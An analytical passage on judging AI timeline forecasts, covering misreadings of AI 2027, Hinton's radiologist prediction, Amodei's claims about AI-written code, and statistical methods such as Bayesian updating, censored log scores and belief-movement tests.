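In January 2026 the Guardian compared the old mode of AI 2027's authors with the date their new model gave when every input was set to Lifland's median. The AI Futures Project found the same mistake in the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had once been confident that a milestone would be reached in 2027.

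Even Lifland's own forecasts differed from the view that newspapers took from his settings. His median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's date, while his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier. He put AGI earlier because the model left out the help that AI would give to hardware research and the wider economy, which he thought made the last stage before AGI too slow.

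The authors accepted some of the blame. They said that comparing the old mode with the new model date was wrong "but tricky", since they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently, and they changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. Critics argued that a title naming one year invites the misreading. The opening page of AI 2027 gives this criticism some support, because Kokotajlo and colleagues likened their task there to predicting "how World War 3 in 2027 would go". They also hoped that concrete predictions would let people "evaluate years later who was right". Evaluating the forecast requires the authors' probabilities as well as their story, and in April 2025 the probabilities were hard to find.

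The title is a poor excuse for the January 2026 reports, however. Readers in the spring of 2025 could understandably have taken 2027 for a confident prediction, but the authors added their note about the mode and the medians to the opening page on 22 November, more than five weeks before the first of those reports. To calculate a delay, reporters needed two numbers of the same kind, such as two medians, and they could have asked for them.

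Forecasters can have trouble recovering even their own old claims. The AI Futures Project's history of its authors' AGI medians combines answers to several different questions. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is inferred from the 30% chance he then gave to machines matching human intelligence by 2040. His late 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and his November 2023 figure was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland could not remember exactly why he had made two of his 2024 revisions. The history still shows a large shift from the 2060s and 2070s to around 2030, but a change of a year or two between entries may only reflect a change of question.

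### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a famous forecast at a 2016 conference on the business of machine learning. He told radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, that they were like the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff. According to the website of the podcast Data Skeptic, he urged people to "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, then added that "it might be ten years". A slightly paraphrased version in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* includes two reasons, that deep learning could get far more experience than a person and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

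Later writers broadened Hinton's claim and usually left out the ten years. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic in 2024 understood Hinton to have predicted that the radiologist's job would be obsolete by then. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists can do.

As a forecast about jobs, it failed badly. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, cites figures from an article by Deena Mousa. In 2025 American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, vacancy rates were the highest ever, and the average income of $520,000 was over 48% higher than in 2015. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching.

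Taken as a forecast about reading images, it did somewhat better. Developers had some success where they had plenty of clean data, but most of their models could detect only one finding in one type of image. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. So Hinton was right only if doing better than radiologists on some individual findings is enough. If he meant reading images in general, the five-year version failed in 2021. The ten-year deadline was November 2026. In 2025 Gans still thought AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for, so it would have had to improve greatly in the final year to meet that deadline.

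Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie. The Decoder reports that he now sees AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" as well as more accurate. Limiting the forecast to image analysis fits his words about doing better than radiologists, but not his advice to stop training them. If AI took over only the images, hospitals would still need radiologists for the other two-thirds of the work, and there would be no reason to stop the training. The timing also mattered because it made the advice urgent.

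Gans separates the forecast from the advice for a related reason. Hinton was an expert on what deep learning could do with an image, but the demand for radiologists also depended on rules and incentives outside his expertise. American regulators require a new approval when a developer retrains an approved model, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once.

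### Amodei on 90% of the code

Dario Amodei answered a question about AI and employment at a public meeting on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

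Amodei made a fairly firm forecast for June to September 2025 and a hedged one for March 2026. Three days after he made them, Fortune (2025) quoted the hedged forecast correctly in the text but wrote in a picture caption that he had said AI "will" be writing all code in a year.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. That autumn, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt checked the 90% forecast, charitably assuming that it was about Anthropic. From conversations with employees and Amodei's statements, Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing around half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. By this measure, the usual one for a programmer's output, the forecast was wrong. It was right for a minority of teams, where the share was around 90%. It may also have been right for the whole company if one counts all code that was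 at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away. Many people understood the forecast as a claim about all professional programmers, and in that sense it was much further off.

Amodei later moved between these readings. In September he put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer, and Greenblatt blamed Amodei more than he blamed them. Amodei also complained that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. He had a point, since he had said from the start that programmers would still have work to do.

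Greenblatt thought the miss was minor. He took the middle of "three to six months" as Amodei's median and suggested that this implied about a 65% chance of the forecast coming true within six months. Forecasts with that probability should fail about a third of the time. He was more troubled that Amodei would not admit the miss, and took this as a warning about how Anthropic would handle a bigger one. He also doubted that the share of code written by AI was a useful measure. Because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, he guessed that engineers with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive.

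By late January 2026 the share had apparently passed 90%. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Cherny was right, the firm forecast was less than five months late for Anthropic and the hedged one came true more than a month early. But this was another informal remark by an Anthropic executive, and Greenblatt had asked the company to publish a defined and measured figure because such remarks had proved unreliable. Outside the leading companies the share was probably lower. In June 2026 Amodei claimed only that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies.

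### Anthropic on powerful AI

Anthropic has made a much larger forecast about what it calls powerful AI. Its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan defined the term by four properties. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface a human worker uses, work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines through digital connections.

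The forecast date is harder to establish than the definition. When Anthropic presented the recommendations on its website, it said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and attributed this forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is more cautious, as Greenblatt noted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The submission itself, dated 6 March (Anthropic, 2025), is also more cautious. Amodei gave other versions of the forecast at the meeting four days later and in two essays, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026).

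| Statement | Wording | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | None |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| Anthropic, same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Anthropic, website, March 2025 | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | First half of 2027 |
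| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | Two, three, "maybe four years", at "70 or 80 percent confidence" | March 2029 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Perhaps 1–2 years, perhaps "considerably further out" | None |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" if AI's scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | Mid-2028, if they hold |

If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, a critic can quote the website and call the forecast a miss, while a defender can quote the essays and say that nobody promised anything. No outcome could prove the statements with "could" wrong, so they would earn little credit if powerful AI arrived on time. But Anthropic repeated the firm version elsewhere, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed something like it in September 2025, so it is fair to hold the company to that version.

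Greenblatt tried to make the firm version checkable in November 2025. He read "early 2027" generously as the first half of the year. He then asked what powerful AI would have to be able to do, and inferred three abilities from Amodei's descriptions:

- carry on AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do nearly all the scientific research work that can be done remotely at a typical company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
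- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not necessarily all of them at once.

If AI were obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027, he would call the prediction clearly false. He thought AI research would be the easiest to check, at least for people inside the companies. An AI that a company was keeping secret would still count, so people outside the company could learn the result later. Anthropic had given no probability, so he supposed it meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

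Greenblatt did not want to wait until 2027 to check the forecast, so he also worked out what Anthropic should expect before then. He compressed the timeline in AI 2027 to about 60% of its length, so that it ended in powerful AI in March 2027. On this schedule, AI would make research engineers almost 3 times as fast in June 2026 and 5 times as fast in September, and would automate their work almost completely in December. Greenblatt himself expected AI to make them only 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026.

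The estimates that Lifland and his colleagues collected in August 2026 allow a rough comparison. The average of 4 times from the survey of Anthropic's employees would put the company close to the compressed schedule, while Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times would put it well behind. Both estimates are higher than Greenblatt expected even for December. But they are about programming, and Greenblatt was measuring an engineer's whole job, including design and meetings, where AI probably helps less. Anthropic also never endorsed his schedule, so falling behind it would be evidence against his reconstruction as well as the company's forecast.

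The firm version is not yet due. If it fails, Greenblatt would not conclude much from one failed forecast made at 50%, but he would expect Anthropic to admit the failure. Amodei has already described his record in a way that could make that admission unnecessary. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is small for a forecast about the coming decade, but two extra years would roughly double the time allowed for a forecast made in March 2025 about early 2027.

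### Conditions and warnings

If a slowdown comes, nobody can score a forecast made "assuming no slowdown" as right or wrong. The AI 2027 team published such a forecast in November 2026, and recent events may test that assumption.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), hoping to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities. He expected progress to "still seem fast" and was not asking for a halt. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing for its public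 share sale that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

A warning may cause the slowdown that makes it false. The sociologist Robert Merton described such self-defeating prophecies in 1936, arguing that a public prediction becomes part of the situation and can change what people do. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that the masses would sink further into misery, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped to prevent that outcome. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027 and then urged the industry to take longer over it. If the industry does, the forecast may fail partly because people believed it.

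Both arguments are legitimate, but a forecaster could use them to explain away any failed forecast. The simplest protection is to accept only conditions the forecaster stated in advance. Simon's later excuse about chess fails this test. The condition also needs a measurable threshold. For example, "no agreement or law that holds the largest training runs below their 2026 size for six months" would be much easier to check than "no substantial slowdown".

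Even a real slowdown excuses only the delay it caused. A two-week pause at one company might explain why a milestone came a few weeks late, but not why one forecast for 2027 was still missing in 2029, unless the forecaster could show that the pause had led to a much longer delay.

A forecaster can also put a probability on the condition. Suppose someone sees a 25% chance of a substantial slowdown, and gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by its deadline if there is no slowdown and a 20% chance if there is. The overall chance is 0.75 × 70% plus 0.25 × 20%, or 57.5%. If the slowdown comes and the milestone doesn't, the 70% remains untested, but the forecaster can still be judged on the 25% and the 57.5%. Over many forecasts, someone who gives each condition a 90% chance of holding should see about one in ten fail. If half of them fail, the forecaster has misjudged the conditions.

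Anyone who claims that a warning prevented the outcome it predicted should be able to name the people who acted on it and show how their actions changed the outcome. Hinton could not make this claim about radiologists, because nine years after he said hospitals should stop training them, American programmes were offering more places than ever.

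## Working out what an uneventful date shows

A reader who knows what probabilities a forecaster gave can use simple arithmetic to work out how much a missed date counts against them. It usually counts for little if the forecaster spread probability over many years, and for far more if they were nearly certain or renew the same bold forecast every year.

### Updating when nothing happens

The invented forecaster in the previous section gave a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026 and a 16% chance in 2027. If both years pass without it, the forecaster can rule out outcomes that had a combined probability of 24%. The probabilities of the remaining outcomes add up to 76% and must now add up to 100%, so the forecaster divides each one by 0.76.

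| When the milestone is reached | Original forecast | After a quiet 2026 | After a quiet 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | – | – |
| 2027 | 16% | 17% | – |
| 2028 | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 2030 | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| 2031 | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Later, or never | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 55% | 51% | 41% |
| Median | May 2030 | November 2030 | After 2031 |

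The median has moved back by more than a year and a half, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone did not arrive. A later median therefore does not by itself show that the forecaster has backed away from the original forecast. Someone who always gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in the next twelve months will always have a median about six and a half years away. To a hostile reader, that person will seem to postpone the prediction every year.

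A reader can check whether a forecaster has really changed their mind by calculating this automatic shift and subtracting it from the total change. In Redwood Research's post on GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. It went from 25% in January 2025 to 15% in August. Even if he had spread the 25% evenly over four years, the first eight months would have held only about four percentage points, and losing them would have brought his forecast down to about 22%, so most of the fall was a real change of mind. He had thought that AI might by then complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time, and it could not. The passage of time also explains very little of the AI 2027 team's revisions that year, which moved medians by years within a few months.

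The table has another effect, which many people find strange. The quiet years make the milestone less likely to arrive by 2030 but more likely to arrive in 2028, where the chance rises from 13% to 17%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied this pattern with a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. If the searcher has opened *i* of *n* drawers without success, and the chance that the letter was in the desk began at *L*, then

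- the chance that it is in the desk at all is *L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*);
- the chance that it is in the next drawer is *L* / (*n* − *iL*).

After four empty drawers, the first chance has fallen from 80% to 67% and the second has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%.

Falk and her colleagues gave this problem, or a matching one about a late bus, to 61 students. None gave a correct set of numbers. Many kept the 80% fixed however many drawers were empty, and many others kept the 10% fixed. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group got it right, but none of them could then solve the bus problem. Commentators on AI face the same kind of problem as the bus one. After a missed date, a forecaster can consistently say that the milestone is now less likely to arrive this decade but more likely to arrive next year than it used to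 be, though this may sound evasive.

Failure can also make the next attempt less promising. The research group Epoch AI describes a method, developed by Tom Davidson, that can treat each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI as a failed attempt to build AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Because the difficulty of the task is unknown, each failure is evidence that it is harder, which lowers the chance of success the following year. Under the simplest rule of this type, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success after 65 failures in a row is 1 in 67.

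Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. A search of the desk eventually runs out of places to look, while a researcher who doesn't know how hard a problem is can go on failing indefinitely. The invented forecast mixes the two patterns. Its chance for the coming year rises from 8% at the start of 2026 to 17% a year later, stays there for 2028 and then slowly declines. A critic who thinks a forecaster has failed to learn from quiet years should ask which of these assumptions the forecast rests on.

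### One quiet date against a rival view

A forecast can lose probability and still be better than its rivals. Judging that requires a second forecast for comparison. Suppose a sceptic gave the milestone a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and it did not arrive. The forecaster had given that outcome a 76% chance, and the sceptic 97%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one view divided by its probability under the other, which here is 0.76 / 0.97, or about 0.78.

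A reader who first thought the two equally credible should now put the odds at 0.78 to 1, or about 44:56 in the sceptic's favour. If the milestone had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.24 / 0.03, or 8 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, making the odds 89:11.

The sceptic gains a little credibility from an uneventful date and loses a lot from an eventful one, but this is fair because an uneventful date is much more likely. A reader who trusts the two equally gives the milestone a 13.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, halfway between the forecaster's 24% and the sceptic's 3%. The forecaster's credibility therefore has a 13.5% chance of rising from 50% to 89% and an 86.5% chance of falling to 44%. The probability-weighted average of those outcomes is 50%, the same as the starting value.

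An uneventful date counts much more heavily against an overconfident forecaster. Herbert Simon attached no probability to his chess prediction, but if his "will" meant 90%, and a sceptic of the day would have said 20%, then the uneventful decade counted 8 to 1 against him (0.8 / 0.1).

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. Participants overreacted to evidence that should have raised their confidence in one possibility from 50% to less than 60%, and underreacted to evidence that should have raised it to two-thirds or more. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

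The quiet end of 2027 in the example should move a reader to 56%, which is in the range where people overreact. The researchers' fitted curve implies that a typical participant would have gone only slightly too far, to about 57%, and would have treated the 8-to-1 evidence from an arrival as less than 5 to 1. An overreaction of about one percentage point is far too small to explain why commentators treat a disappointing year as proof. They are more likely to have misread the forecast, or to have assumed that it was much more confident than it was.

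### Scoring a forecast that is still open

The same comparison can be made by scoring the forecaster and the sceptic. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. For a quiet 2027, the forecaster scores −ln 0.76, or 0.274, and the sceptic scores −ln 0.97, or 0.030. The difference of 0.244 is the likelihood ratio on a logarithmic scale, since e<sup>−0.244</sup> is 0.78.

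A forecaster might object that nobody should score a forecast before the event has either happened or become impossible. Statisticians solved this problem for medical trials, which often end while some patients are still alive. They call such observations *right-censored*, because the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by a certain time. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, deal with the same problem in forecasts of floods and strong winds at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. If *F*(*τ*) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the cut-off *τ*, their version of the logarithmic score works as follows:

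- if the event happened before *τ*, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the time when it happened;
- if it has not happened by *τ*, the penalty is −ln(1 − *F*(*τ*)), where 1 − *F*(*τ*) is the probability of "not yet".

This score is *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose the invented forecaster believes the 24% figure but publishes 10% to look better if nothing happens. The penalty then falls from 0.27 to 0.11 if 2027 is quiet, but rises from 1.43 to 2.30 if there is an arrival. Weighted by the forecaster's real beliefs, the expected penalty is 0.63 for publishing 10% and 0.55 for publishing 24%. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, arrive at the same formula for cases in which the cut-off varies, and credit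 Rindt and colleagues with proving it proper in 2022. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proved the same property for an extension of the logarithmic score to censored data.

Some obvious ways of scoring open forecasts do not have this property. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after varying numbers of months, and five forecasters who predict when each will fail. One forecaster has the best information and uses it perfectly, and another has the same information but always expects failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those products, the forecaster who always expected failure too soon came first. Anyone who grades AI forecasts using only the milestones that AI has already reached will make the same mistake and favour people whose timelines are too short. Using only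 missed dates will instead favour people whose timelines are too long.

The cut-off can also change how forecasters rank. In the simulation, one forecaster had good information but predicted dates that were too late, and another had less information but used it correctly. On a standard score that adds up squared errors over all dates to the cut-off, the first did better at six months and the second at twelve. On the logarithmic score, the first did better at both. Jonkers and colleagues also assume that the time when observation stops carries no extra information about when the event will happen. Commentators violate this assumption if they wait for a disappointing product launch before announcing a verdict, so it is safer to score forecasts on dates fixed in advance.

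A score at the end of 2027 can't test what a forecaster expected after 2027. Two people who both gave the milestone a 24% chance of arriving by then get the same penalty, even if one was sure it would come by the end of 2028 and the other thought it would come by the end of 2027 or never. Medians are even less informative. Taggart and colleagues show how to score a median before the event has happened, by treating every date after the cut-off as if it were the cut-off. Medians of 2030 and 2045 then get identical scores at the end of 2027.

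### When quiet years add up

Weak evidence becomes strong if there is enough of it. Suppose that one forecaster says every January that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving that year, and a sceptic says 5%. Each year without the milestone has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, for the forecaster's view relative to the sceptic's, and the ratios for successive years multiply.

| Quiet years in a row | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
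|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 39:61 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 29:71 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 20:80 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14:86 |

After four years, the evidence is about 6 to 1 against the forecaster, although no single year's evidence was as strong as 2 to 1. The yearly ratios can be multiplied even if the years are not independent, because each January both people already know that the earlier years were quiet.

The bolder forecaster loses so much because they repeat the same 40% forecast every year. That amounts to an 87% chance of the milestone within four years, a figure few people would give if asked for it directly. The forecaster in the first table loses much less. If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2031, six years into that forecast, the forecaster will have given this outcome a 39% chance. The ratio of that to a sceptic's 91% is 0.43, roughly what the bolder forecaster reaches in two years.

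The bold forecaster can still come out ahead if the milestone arrives soon enough. If it arrives in the fifth year, the bold forecaster gains a factor of 8 (40% against 5%). This raises the total from 0.16 after four uneventful years to about 1.3, putting the bold forecaster slightly ahead of the sceptic. If it arrives in the sixth year, the same factor raises the total to only 0.8, which does not make up for the five uneventful years, so the sceptic stays ahead.

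Readers are likely to make the opposite mistake. Augenblick and colleagues found that people who overrate a single piece of weak evidence also pay too little attention to how many pieces there are. If the public does the same, it will read too much into the first missed date and too little into the fourth.

### When "only the timing was wrong" is a fair defence

When a predicted date passes without the event, the forecaster often replies that only the timing was wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts, found this defence common among those whose predictions had failed. It is sometimes correct, but an uneventful date is consistent with both a late event and one that will never happen, so the forecaster needs other evidence to tell them apart.

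The best such evidence is that the process the forecaster described was visibly under way when the deadline came. Geoffrey Hinton used the timing defence for his 2016 forecast about radiologists, and there was some evidence of this kind for the reading of images. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that American regulators had approved more than 1,000 medical uses of AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, one program measured kidney volume instantly, saving a doctor 15 to 30 minutes per image. Most of these tools still looked for only one thing, but that might well be the case if the change Hinton predicted were simply late.

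*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. The average radiologist's caseload rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. If AI was helping to increase the need for radiologists, a forecast that it would reduce that need was wrong about more than timing. AI could still replace radiologists, but that would require a change that had not begun by 2026.

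It also matters whether the forecaster allowed for the delay beforehand. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Hinton could have made rules of this kind part of his forecast in 2016 by naming them as a possible obstacle to AI, but his only allowance for delay was the longer, ten-year deadline.

A forecaster who allowed for delay doesn't need the timing defence, because their forecast already receives a smaller penalty when the milestone is late. Someone who gave a milestone a 24% chance of arriving by 2027, because delays are common, receives a penalty of only 0.27 if 2027 passes without it, compared with 1.61 for someone who gave it 80%. The second forecaster cannot use the timing defence afterwards to claim the smaller penalty.

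A new date is a new forecast, and it doesn't erase the penalty for the old one. The trainee radiologist who wrote about Hinton in The New Republic complained that such predictions "can always be updated", however often they fail. In 2023 Hinton had said that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. Revising a forecast is fine, and better than refusing to revise it. But the complaint is fair if the forecaster treats each revision as a fresh start, because then no number of years without the predicted event could count against the underlying idea.

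Finally, a reader should ask whether anybody's decision depended on the date. The leaders of the Mayo Clinic's radiology department, who had heard Hinton's forecast, set up a group in 2016 to study the technology and decided to invest in it. By 2025 the department had 40 people working on AI, and its staff of radiologists had grown by 55%. The leaders needed to know only that AI was going to matter when they decided to invest, and Hinton was right about that.

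The date was the most important part of the forecast for students choosing a career. An American radiologist trains for about ten years after college, so someone who gave up on radiology in 2016 would otherwise have started work during a shortage, at about the time Hinton's longer deadline ran out. The trainee knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and for them "only the timing was wrong" is no defence of the forecast.

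The number of students AI deterred from radiology is uncertain. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 476 medical students in Saudi Arabia. Of these, 125 ranked radiology among their top three choices, and 139 said they would have done so if they had ignored AI. The researchers concluded that worry about AI had deterred students, but the difference between the two totals was not statistically significant by their own test. The questions were also about AI in general, not Hinton's deadline.

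### Testing a forecast that swings

Forecasters sometimes change their minds so often that critics stop believing any of their numbers. But a forecaster who learns something ought to change the forecast, so some movement is unavoidable. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) works out how much movement to expect from someone who handles evidence correctly.

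They measure *movement* by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability, so uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They show that, for a forecaster who reasons correctly, the expected movement from the first forecast until the question is settled equals the initial uncertainty.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

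The equality holds because a sensible forecaster cannot expect their probability to move in a particular direction. If they expected it to be higher tomorrow, they would raise it today. Suppose a forecast stands at 30% and will move tomorrow to 20% or 40%, with equal chances. The squared change is 0.01 in either case. Uncertainty is now 0.21 and will be 0.16 or 0.24 tomorrow, which average 0.20, so it also falls by 0.01 on average. The same equality holds at every later step until the question is settled.

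A forecaster might give a milestone a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, lower the forecast to 8% after a disappointing year, raise it to 15%, and then raise it to 55% when a new measurement suggests much faster progress. The squares of these three changes are 0.0256, 0.0049 and 0.16, which add up to 0.19. When the question is settled, the final change adds 0.20 if the milestone arrives (55% to 100%) and 0.30 if it does not (55% to 0%), so total movement is 0.39 or 0.49. The expected total at the start was 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.18.

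The forecaster has moved more than twice as much as expected, but a critic cannot conclude much from this. The expected 0.18 is an average over everything that might have happened, and individual paths vary widely around it. A forecaster who stayed at 24% until the milestone happened would have a movement of 0.58 from a single change, which is more than either version of the swinging path.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated limits on how often a correct reasoner can produce a given amount of movement. If the reasoner starts at 24%, movement of 0.49 or more can happen up to 37% of the time. Under their tighter formula, a critic with only one path would need to see movement of about 2.3 to be 95% confident that the reasoning was flawed. They think their limits are stricter than necessary, but 0.49 is still far below 2.3.

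A forecast that barely moves proves even less. If the 24% falls steadily to zero over 24 quiet months, the total movement is less than 0.003, which is what a correct reasoner should produce when there is no other news. Augenblick and Rabin show that a critic can never reject a single path for having too little movement.

Many questions together can give a clear answer. One rule of thumb is to use the standard statistical test only when the total movement reaches 3, which would take about seventeen settled questions with the same 24% starting point. A forecasting project provided far more data than that, with over 3,000 people estimating the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than they should have. People whose estimates moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so excessive movement seems to be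 partly a personal habit.

Augenblick and colleagues found that prices in a sports betting market and in options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was near. If the pattern carries over to AI, forecasters are most likely to overreact to news when the date is still years off.

The test also requires the probability of one fixed event by one fixed date, so it can't be applied to a series of median dates like the one the AI 2027 forecasters have published. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a quantity with no known limits, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a correct reasoner, because a shift that is large on one scale may be small on another. Medians raise the same problem. A two-year move is large for someone who was sure to within six months but small for someone whose range covered forty years. To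 use the test on the AI 2027 forecasters, a critic would need their probabilities for a single milestone by a single date, recorded at each revision, and the same for many other questions.

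## Grading a forecast whose main date lies ahead

Before a forecast's main date, readers can check its interim predictions. AI 2027 put superintelligence at the end of 2027, but it also predicted a benchmark score for mid-2025 and a company's revenue for the end of that year. Checking such predictions shows whether events began as predicted. It is harder to combine the results into a single verdict, and harder still to say whether an accurate start makes the later claims more believable.

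### The February 2026 grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied a simple method to their own scenario. A forecaster writes a detailed account of the future and later checks whether events are following roughly the same course. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the account and adjusts its remaining dates to match.

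The comparison gives a *pace multiplier*, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, less than three months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. Dividing the shorter time by the longer gives a little under a half, and the published figure was 0.44.

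The calculation is less obvious when events fall short of the target. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That was a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or about a fifth. At the end of the year the best score was still only 81%. Counting points this way treats them all as equally hard to gain, although the faults AI has not yet fixed may well be the hardest.

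| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well below 1 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | Slower than one, level with the other | 0.66 or 1.04 |
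| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Substantial growth | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule | Near 1 |

The forecast's good result for computing power may not have extended to the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But they were very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

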